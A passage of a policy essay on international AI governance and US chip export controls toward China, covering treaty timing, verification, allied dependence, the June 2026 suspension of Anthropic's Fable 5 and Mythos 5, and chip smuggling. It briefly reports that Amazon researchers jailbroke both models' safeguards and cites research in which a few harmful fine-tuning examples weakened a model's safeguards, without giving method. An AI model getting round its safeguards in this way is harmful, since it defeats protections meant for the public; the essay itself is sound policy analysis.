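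A government that thinks there should never be international rules has no reason to use its leverage as a supplier to get them. It can still build a coalition, but only for other purposes, such as selling more chips or securing minerals. At the end of 2026, the government with the most leverage publicly opposed most of the safety measures its leverage might secure, although a deal with China alone would not necessarily conflict with its rejection of global governance.

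Waiting until it is no longer too early for international rules can mean waiting indefinitely, because each new generation of models raises new questions and there is always a reason to wait for the next one. A government that does intend to negotiate later could show it by naming in advance the evidence or the date that would lead it to start.

### What supporters of early rules want

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has been warning about AI since 2017. In September 2025 he asked the Security Council for a binding treaty within a year to ban weapons that operate without human control. The General Assembly had just created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When the dialogue first met in July 2026, he told delegates that "we may be the last generation able to set the terms" on which people live with machines, The Stack reported. On 23 November,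 four days after Trump spoke in Shenzhen, he called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on guardrails and global standards for frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Such an agreement would include the country that matters most, but not about 190 others.

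In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies also asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones. They wanted governments to be able to limit the pace if they needed to, but did not ask for an immediate limit. A person who thinks binding rules are premature could therefore sign the letter without contradiction.

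Early rules can mean a treaty, a deal between two countries, or preparation for either. A good argument against a detailed treaty may not apply to the other options.

### Whether anyone knows enough

Perhaps the most natural reason to wait is that nobody understands the risks well. In June 2026 the UN's scientific panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" while outpacing "both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. This finding supports waiting, because lawmakers may regulate the wrong thing if scientists do not understand AI, but it also supports acting now, because if AI is outrunning governments, they will be further behind next year.

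Early rules risk regulating the wrong thing. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge recalled an early royal commission on the motor car that thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. His general point, now called the Collingridge dilemma, is that people can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

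The dilemma that supporters of early rules often cite identifies a drawback to acting early and another to acting late, but not which is greater. That depends on how quickly the technology becomes entrenched and on which mistakes people can undo. Kratsios himself gave evidence that AI is becoming entrenched quickly. He said in India that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that a billion people used the leading American platforms, more than three-quarters of them outside the United States. With that much money invested and that many people using the platforms, investors and customers will resist limits introduced later.

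A government can repeal a needless rule, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Kratsios's example of nuclear power does show that repeal can take decades and that the lost benefits are large. But critics of nuclear regulation mostly blame national licensing rules, and reactors spread to many countries under international inspection. His example is therefore stronger evidence against heavy domestic regulation than against an agreement between states.

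A better argument for waiting is Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little because that year's models were too weak. On this view, waiting gives researchers stronger models to study, and the reason to wait ends once those models exist. By September 2026 he wanted companies to agree on common standards and limits. Anyone who still wants to wait needs to explain what researchers would learn from another year.

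Waiting also delays rules by more than it seems to, because negotiations are slow. It took eleven years to get from the first American proposals for the IAEA to a working agency. If AI negotiations took only three years and a leading developer released a new model every four months, talks that began now would produce rules nine models later. If governments first waited two years for better evidence, the rules would arrive fifteen models later. Nobody has to know in 2026 exactly what a treaty should require, because no treaty would take effect that year and the negotiators would keep learning as they talked.

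The same speed is a problem for supporters of early rules. In a September 2025 speech, Guterres launched the Global Dialogue as part of a system that could "keep pace with the fastest-moving technology in human history". But according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, governments will meet in the dialogue only once a year. At the assumed pace, a developer would release three models between meetings.

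Limited knowledge about AI is a good reason to leave detailed technical requirements out of a treaty, but not to delay duties to test models, report incidents and share the results. These duties would add to that knowledge, and they would be a small burden if the dangers turned out to be small. The UN panel's 40 experts are supposed to replace "hype and fear with shared evidence", according to the United Nations in India. That will be hard if developers do not have to share what they know.

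### Rules that go out of date

A rule that was sensible when lawmakers wrote it can stop working as the technology changes. This happened to the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute. Negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, when very few models had used that much, so it was a reasonable way to pick out the most capable ones. A year later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the leading American models of the time on many tests. DeepSeek's technical report gives the model 37 billion active parameters, meaning the ones it uses for any one piece of text, and 14.8 trillion pieces of training text. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each active parameter and piece of text:

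6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek-V3 therefore used only about a third of the compute that would have triggered the stricter duties. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold. So even before the duties began to apply in August 2025, the threshold excluded some models near the frontier and included others well behind it.

The EU had allowed for this by letting the European Commission change the threshold without a new law and apply the stricter duties to models below it. So the example is an argument against fixed numbers, and it applies to supply chain controls as well. The American chip controls of October 2022 covered chips that exceeded set limits on both computing speed and the speed of data transfer between chips. Nvidia slowed the data transfer and sold the resulting chip, the A800, to China. BIS closed the gap a year later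 by rewriting the rule.

International treaties are usually hard to amend. In 1999 the members of the IAEA approved an amendment to enlarge its board of governors, and 25 years later too few had ratified it for it to take effect. A training threshold that could be changed only through the same procedure would be useless within a few years.

Treaty drafters can make limits easier to update by putting the numbers in an annex and letting a smaller body change them, much as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals lets its parties tighten existing limits without a new round of ratification. This answers the objection that treaties are hard to amend, but it strengthens Kratsios's objection, because a body that can lower a training limit by majority vote has exactly the kind of power over national policy that he rejects. The Chinese government might not like it much better.

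An expiry date requires less of the parties. If a treaty lapses after three years unless they renew it, a bad rule does not last and no state has to accept a future change that it opposes. This would suit rules on testing and reporting, but it would suit a pacing agreement less well, because the approaching date would give each side a reason to stockpile chips and prepare to race. The parties could reduce that danger, but not remove it, by starting renewal talks early.

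### Who would write the rules for whom

Only a few countries develop frontier models, but all 193 members of the UN have a vote in the General Assembly. Critics of global rules can object that most members would be regulating other countries' industries. A country with no frontier developers loses little directly if a rule slows development, so it may give too little weight to the harm from the delay.

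The states in question disagree. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Security Council that a few countries do most of the creating and regulating of AI, and that the rest of the world needs a global framework to limit the harm those countries could do. A country without a frontier developer can still suffer a cyberattack or a pandemic. The plan to put control first also has a version of the problem that critics see at the UN, because the five supplier governments would set conditions for everyone else and most countries would have no vote.

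A majority of states could not impose a treaty on the United States, because a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. General Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding, and the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution. The United States proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which passed by consensus in 2024.

A milder version of the objection still holds. When every state has a voice, talks about safety expand to cover many other subjects. Speakers at the Security Council also asked for technology transfer, training programmes, data infrastructure and access to computing power. These requests are reasonable, and poorer countries may insist on them before they agree to anything, but they slow down a universal agreement. A limit on frontier training that the United States and China accepted would not have to wait for a universal agreement. This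 is a reason to begin with a small group of states, which governments could do now.

### Rules that bind only the honest

Suppose two countries agree to limit training runs, but neither can see into the other's data centres. If one cheats, the other loses its lead and may not find out until it is too late. Each government knows this beforehand, so even one that would prefer mutual restraint may refuse to sign, or may cheat first.

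Supporters of early rules accept much of this. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Security Council that agreements on AI "need to be verifiable" because countries may not trust one another. He said researchers were working on ways to check such agreements through software and hardware. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also asked for tools that are not yet finished.

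One possible answer is that export controls are also hard to enforce. Huawei obtained millions of advanced chips through the compliance failure at TSMC, and US officials did not conclude that the controls should wait until they worked perfectly. But a leaky pacing agreement can do more harm to those who follow it than a leaky export control does. The export control still slows the buyer and rarely leaves the supplier much worse off than it would be with no control. Under a pacing agreement, a party that complies can fall behind one that cheats, and may end up worse off than with no agreement.

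How much enforcement matters depends on what the rule requires. A state that fails to share a safety test gains little over one that does, so governments can start sharing research before anyone can check on them. Enforcement matters more for reporting duties, though less than for stricter rules. Some operators would lie, but the declarations would give inspectors a list of data centres to compare with satellite images and records of chip sales. Reporting would therefore help make stricter rules enforceable.

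None of this answers the best argument that a binding limit on frontier training would be premature. The draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues relies on control of chips to address that argument. A government could fully accept the argument and still start work immediately on reporting requirements and ways to verify compliance with a limit.

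## The case that control drives away the states whose agreement is needed

Plans that put control first and plans for an early treaty both eventually need China's agreement. Some critics think withholding chips makes that agreement less likely. They think control of the supply chain helps cause the distrust between Washington and Beijing and pushes America's allies to rely less on the United States. If they are right, a government that spends years strengthening its control will have more to offer, but fewer states will believe it.

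### The security dilemma with chips

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz used the term "security dilemma" to describe how two states can end up arming against each other even if neither wants a conflict. One state takes a step to protect itself. Its rival cannot be sure the step is only defensive, so it arms, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

AI chips fit the pattern well. Suppose the United States fears Chinese cyberattacks and bans the sale of advanced chips to China. American officials consider this defensive, but Chinese officials see American companies buying the same chips in growing numbers and conclude that the United States wants a lead big enough to dictate terms. They pay for new chip factories, tolerate smuggling and restrict rare earth exports. American officials take this as evidence that China is preparing for a contest, and tighten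 the controls.

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Nobody can sort AI chips this way, because the same processors can train a model to read X-rays or to find flaws in a power grid's software. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers, since a model that finds flaws also helps defenders fix them.

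*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review, warns that the danger could go beyond a trade war. Many American policymakers believe that the first country to build AI with human-level general abilities would gain a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. If Beijing came to share this belief, and thought that American companies were close to such a system, it might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips. Either side might also consider attacking the other's data centres. One government's belief that the other was ahead would be enough, even if mistaken. So far, however, Beijing's known responses to the controls have been trade measures and investment in its own industry.

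Supporters of control can answer that selling the chips would not end the security dilemma, because a China with all the chips it wanted would frighten Washington, which might then race harder. They can also point out that rivals in a security dilemma sometimes reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply but still signed limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, because each had weapons that the other wanted to limit.

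### Why a safety proposal can look like containment

A safety proposal is evidence of a state's good intentions only if a hostile state would be less likely to make it. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that Washington mainly wants safety and a 50% chance that it mainly wants to hold China back. Washington then proposes a limit on training runs. If a government that wanted safety would propose this 80% of the time, and one that wanted to hold China back would propose it 20% of the time, the officials should now think there is an 80% chance that Washington mainly wants safety.

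Chip controls can spoil this in two ways. They may lower the officials' starting estimate, say to 20%. They also help give America a lead that a training limit would lock in, so a government bent on containment might propose the limit just as often as one that wanted safety. The table gives the officials' estimate, after they hear the proposal, that Washington mainly wants safety:

| Estimate before the proposal | If a containing government would propose the limit 20% of the time | If it would propose the limit 80% of the time |
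|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |

When the controls have both effects, the officials learn nothing from the proposal, and their estimate stays at 20%. In the earlier example of the bargain that Salib and Goldstein want, China would sign only if its estimated chances of losing the chips by refusing and of securing them by signing added up to more than 1.5. If officials who doubt Washington's motives are certain that refusing would lose China the chips, but also see only a 20% chance that Washington will keep its promise, the total is 1.2 and China would not sign.

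Given these numbers, Washington might also be able to solve the problem by proposing measures that a government intent on containment would not, such as a limit that binds American companies first. Lifland's early American pause, partly meant to show China that the United States is serious, would work the same way.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, makes a version of this argument against Anthropic. The company argues both that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. Better evidence that AI is dangerous strengthens both claims, so it also gives Beijing more reason to think that American developers are part of a national security project. Reports in early June that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks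 can only have added to that suspicion. The essay concludes that if Washington treats frontier AI purely as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will see "every safety standard as a potential instrument of exclusion".

But a state can sign a deal even if it deeply distrusts the other side's motives, as long as it gains from the deal and can check that the other side complies. The example therefore shows why rivals give little weight to each other's unverified statements, but it doesn't show whether a verified exchange of chips for safety measures would also fail.

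### How Beijing answered Amodei

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, asked for both China's cooperation and continued chip controls. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*.

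*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributed a harsher reply to the commerce ministry, quoting it as calling the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. The ministry was probably responding to something else. On 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, it had used nearly the same words to reject American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a normal technical and commercial issue and accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly". Even if the remark was not about Amodei, it is still evidence that Chinese officials see American complaints about AI as attempts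 to hold China back.

The state-run newspaper Global Times gathered three Chinese researchers to criticise the essay. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

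These reactions are weak evidence that control breeds distrust, because China wants the chips and its officials would denounce the controls whether or not the controls had changed their view of American motives. The foreign ministry still said that all parties should work together, and Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI governance ten days later. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had also called for faster work on managing AI security risks, which suggests that Beijing has its own reasons to care about safety.

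Contact between researchers may have suffered more. Academic visits between the two countries had become "tricky and sensitive" by 2026, according to an article carried by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. This could matter a good deal because researchers often work out the details of an agreement before governments are ready to sign one.

The Cairo Review's 2025 essay makes the stronger claim that American policy "has blocked" progress towards an international safety regime. The timing does not support this. Washington imposed its broad chip controls in October 2022, and a year later China attended Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and signed its declaration. The same essay says that the process begun there made much progress over the next 18 months, and that China presented its own network of AI safety organisations in Paris in February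 2025. The controls may have limited what China was willing to agree to, but they did not stop it from taking part.

Distrust is also older than the 2022 controls. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, partly to depend less on foreign suppliers, and it had already blocked several large American internet platforms. Supporters of control conclude that Beijing would suspect American safety proposals even if Nvidia could sell it everything. But American controls also began before 2022. In 2015, for example, Washington stopped Intel from supplying chips to several Chinese supercomputer centres. We can't easily tell how much distrust there would be if the United States had never restricted anything.

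### Dependency or weakness

Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor enough chips to support one. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes their choice as one between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy their data, keep the best models for itself or cut off the service. If they limit their use of foreign AI to avoid this, they may fall behind in productivity, science and military strength.

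Downloading open-weight models avoids some of the dependency, but Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to stop releasing models once they become dangerous enough. They also think no single middle-sized country can afford to stay at the frontier. They project that the hardware for a leading compute cluster will cost more than $20 billion by 2028. By their count, the other six members of the G7 together had about 7% as much AI compute as the United States in October 2025. They recommend a joint project to build frontier models, and note that 87 of the world's 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

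Such a project could give its members real influence over AI governance, but it would also complicate a pacing agreement. If it succeeded, the agreement would have to include another frontier developer, backed by governments that had spent heavily to catch up. The argument for control depends on there being only a few parties, and a dominant supplier could increase the number of parties by frightening its partners.

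*Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) proposes the more modest aim of keeping dependence from turning into subordination. Middle powers have bargaining power because American industry depends on their chipmaking machines, materials and memory. Brookings advises them not to threaten to withhold these, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid, and hopes instead that mutual need will restrain everyone. Their bargaining power is also limited. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so it would still be subject to American export law.

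Supporters of control see the same dependence as a reason for countries to join a coalition. Japan, South Korea and the European Union have signed up to Pax Silica. Brookings explains that Washington's framework remains the default when middle powers have not built their own. Joining by default is weaker support than agreeing with Washington's aims, though it may be enough for a common export policy.

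### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The danger of dependency became real in June 2026. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos 5 model to selected users because the model was skilled at finding software flaws, and had just released a limited, less capable version called Fable 5. Amazon's security researchers then reportedly found a way to bypass both models' safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Rasser recounts that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. The Commerce Department acted within a day.

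Its letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday, 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the need for the directive and complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the technique uncovered a few minor flaws, all already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them too. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and no independent body could settle the question. The legal basis was also uncertain. The government relied on export law, but the software never leaves the country when a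 foreigner uses a model on an American server. A customer sued on 23 June.

Allied governments got no exemption. Britain asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). NATO and European institutions that had been using Mythos lost access without notice. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had used the time to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which would not have reassured anyone who feared that American safety measures serve those interests.

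### How allied governments responded

The first reaction was anger. The European Commission said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The Star's *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that "we will have done something wrong" if countries did not learn the lesson and "build out and diversify". *Dependence Day?* (2026), from the official French AI and Digital Council, called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

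Three days after the order, the leaders of the G7 countries met at Evian in France and mostly asked for access. They discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for intensive coordination with Washington. Carney agreed that the United States could lead an international coalition on AI, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, which France had at first opposed.

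Supporters of control have a very strong example here. Washington cut off its closest allies without warning. The allies needed access, so within three weeks they were negotiating for it and joining Washington's coalition.

The opposite reading is that states can join a coalition quickly but need years to build an alternative, so the harm to Washington will show up later. European budgets show little sign of it yet. The EU announced measures on technological sovereignty on 3 June, before the order, so they cannot count as a response. On 30 July the Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. Brookings notes that Europe's public commitment to these centres has shrunk since early 2025 and remains far below what American companies are spending.

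How Washington used its control may have mattered more than having it. Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, defended the curbs as brief and meant to protect infrastructure, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep...* (2026). But the government published no criteria and made no exceptions for friendly countries. Rasser proposes a statutory agency to review AI security, with a path for the United States and its allies to recognise each other's reviews.

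Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) made a similar point in April, before any of this happened. It described recent American chip policy as "inconsistent and mercurial", and warned middle powers to be careful about trusting their security to AI systems they do not control. It criticizes erratic control that relies on chips alone, and recommends that the United States and its partners also limit training compute and who can use powerful models through the cloud, and manage these limits together.

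Clear rules that allies helped to write would remove much of the resentment, but not all of it. The allies know that the government would still be able to switch off a model, and that the next president could do so without following the rules.

### Who gets to test the models

Restricting access may also make AI less safe more directly. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that when governments restrict models and chips without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to unmonitored channels such as smuggled chips, foreign providers and models downloaded to their own machines, so governments see less of how AI is used. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used forbidden AI tools. This evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not that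 the unmonitored use did more harm than open access would have done.

The June suspension also shut out outside testers. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. The order covered every foreign national, so by its wording the institute's British staff would have needed a licence to continue testing. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*, reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded that the government reverse the decision. Some foreign testers would notice flaws in languages or systems that an American team does not use.

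Cutting states off from the AI supply chain also makes agreement harder. Governments that cannot test a model have to rely on Washington's claims about how dangerous it is. They may reasonably refuse to accept burdensome limits on that basis, especially if they already suspect that the danger is an excuse.

The reply is that testers need access to a model, but they don't need everyone to be able to download it. Washington could license trusted institutes abroad and still keep the weights secure. Gomes himself cites research in which ten harmful training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to weaken a model's safeguards. That model was closed, but its owner let customers adjust it. The owner could withdraw that option, whereas a developer that had published the weights could not. The argument about testing is therefore a strong reason to exempt foreign safety institutes from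 export controls, but a weaker reason to release the most capable models openly.

### What evidence would separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict that China will complain about chip controls and try to make its own chips, so neither reaction is evidence for one account over the other. Loosening the controls would help to distinguish them. It should make China more willing to discuss safety if the controls cause the distrust, even if Washington asks for nothing in return, but less willing if China bargains only when it needs something.

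The events of 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence that control drives states away. The Trump administration loosened chip controls in August and December 2025, and a dialogue on frontier AI was under discussion when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. But The Cairo Review attributes the interest in a dialogue mainly to Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed people. Fear of a new capability could lead both governments to talk whatever happened to chip sales.

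Low-stakes cooperation would be more revealing. Neither side would lose its lead by setting up an emergency hotline or exchanging test methods, so a government that is merely holding out for chips has little reason to refuse unless it wants to use the refusal as pressure. If China dropped such exchanges whenever Washington tightened the controls, and resumed them when Washington relaxed the controls, without getting anything else, distrust would be a better explanation than bargaining.

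The most direct test would be for Washington to promise China a specific number of chips in return for a specific safety measure that both sides could check. If China accepted, leverage would have worked despite the distrust. If China rejected generous terms, citing the risk that Washington would break its promise, that would support the critics, though China might give the same reason if it no longer needed the chips. Chinese companies' slowness to buy the chips that Washington approved in early 2026 could also reflect either distrust or a lack of need.

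If the critics are right, allied governments that lost access in June will move sensitive work to models and data centres outside American control over the next few years, even at a higher price. They will also be slower to adopt safety standards that Washington proposes. If they keep buying American services and adopt those standards anyway, their anger in June will have had little effect on coordination.

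## How strong the leverage is and how long it will last

Salib and Goldstein's proposed bargain works only if China would lose a lot without American chips. Once China can replace them, even a credible threat to withhold them fails. The leverage therefore depends on how much of China's compute Washington can take away and how soon Chinese factories could replace it.

### The gap in compute

Estimates of the American advantage in compute run from about 6 to 1 up to 31 to 1, mostly because they count different things. Rhodium Group starts from a ratio of about 6, comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. The writer Dan Wang puts the ratio at roughly 7 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at about 9. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, arrives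 at 31 by counting only the compute that each country would obtain in 2026. Its figure also assumes that the United States exports no AI chips to China and that nobody smuggles any, though enforcement has never been good enough to stop all smuggling.

American policy causes only part of the compute gap, because Chinese developers are also short of money. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings. Even if Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips without restriction, they would probably buy fewer than American companies do. Washington can threaten to take away only the compute that its policy controls, so it has less leverage than the size of the gap implies.

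Rhodium's scenarios give a better idea of the leverage, because they compare two American policies. In the transactional scenario, Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling, and also withdraws the licences that let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Each scenario has one version in which Chinese chip production stays weak and one in which it grows quickly. The first two rows of the table show how many times more compute the United States has than China:

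| | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| China's loss of compute from strict enforcement | 42% | 71% | 40% |

The last row is calculated from the other two, assuming the American total is the same under both policies. In 2027, for example, China would have a seventh as much compute as the United States under the transactional policy and a twelfth under strict enforcement. Washington could therefore threaten to take away roughly 42% of the compute China would have under the transactional policy.

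If these numbers are right, the leverage will last until at least 2030. If Chinese chip production stays weak, the threat will grow, because China will rely more on compute rented from American companies. If production grows quickly, carrying out the threat would still take away about the same share of China's compute in 2030 as in 2027. But that loss may hurt less in 2030, since China would have more compute left for the uses it values most, such as its military.

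Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either policy. It also considers stopping smuggling and unregulated rental a prerequisite for both. A transactional policy makes little sense if Chinese companies can get the same compute without a transaction.

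### The remote access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, renting advanced AI chips was the largest legal way for Chinese companies to get around American export controls. Since 2023, American rules had required a licence for any sale of these chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to its subsidiary abroad, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company could not buy Nvidia's best chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company that had bought them. BIS began to map these rentals in the summer, after the release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, drew attention to them, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

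The new rule took effect on 19 November, days after BIS released it and while Trump was meeting Xi in Shenzhen. It requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them abroad, if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule covers rentals far too small for a frontier training run. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading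 one customer across connected sites.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". Washington cannot easily repossess chips in another country, but it still has some leverage over their owner, who will want newer ones.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. It exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting requirements. The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to accept orders for advanced chips from unapproved designers.

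*China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies may still rent foreign compute for content recommendation systems, and may rent any amount of compute inside the United States. The American exception looks like an oversight, but it could be useful because a Chinese company that moves its work from Malaysia to Texas puts it where Washington can most easily cut it off. The rule therefore still allows Rhodium's transactional scenario, in which China depends on American cloud companies, and the leases that Chung recommended.

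Early signs suggest that the rule has had an effect. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects, and operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Some of this caution may have more to do with the Megaspeed scandal than with the rule, and it may fade with the publicity.

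### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Chinese buyers have also obtained restricted chips outright. Nanos and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite the restrictions. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. China records where imported goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's as an export to China. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. The servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers. The researchers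 find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. The total is uncertain because the customs category also includes ordinary servers and would include any licensed chips, but prices this high are hard to explain without a great many AI chips.

The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese customers with compute from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to a government statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

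The US Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. By then the Megaspeed case had become a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to Megaspeed's former head. Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him after 11 days. He told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

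The delay matters more for the leverage than the scandal does. Rhodium cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that the listing then stalled for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, US officials left a suspected leak open partly because they feared Beijing's reaction. In the earlier bargaining example, this lowers the chance that China loses the chips if it refuses a deal, and new rules can't raise that chance much unless officials are willing to enforce them.

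### Whether to withhold chips or sell them

Nearly everyone in the American debate wants leverage over China, but they disagree about whether it comes from withholding chips or selling them. The dispute became practical in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export H200 chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews each application individually, provided that the chip is also on sale in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this as a shift from strict exclusion to managed access.

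People who would withhold chips argue that China has nowhere else to get enough of them. Anthropic says that a large American lead by 2028 would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety, and that the chance to secure that lead may not last long. Opponents of chip sales also worry about how much computing power the sales could give China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that sales at the maximum the US government allows would add more than 250% to the total processing power China would otherwise have in 2026. It also concludes that nobody could reliably keep those chips from the Chinese military.

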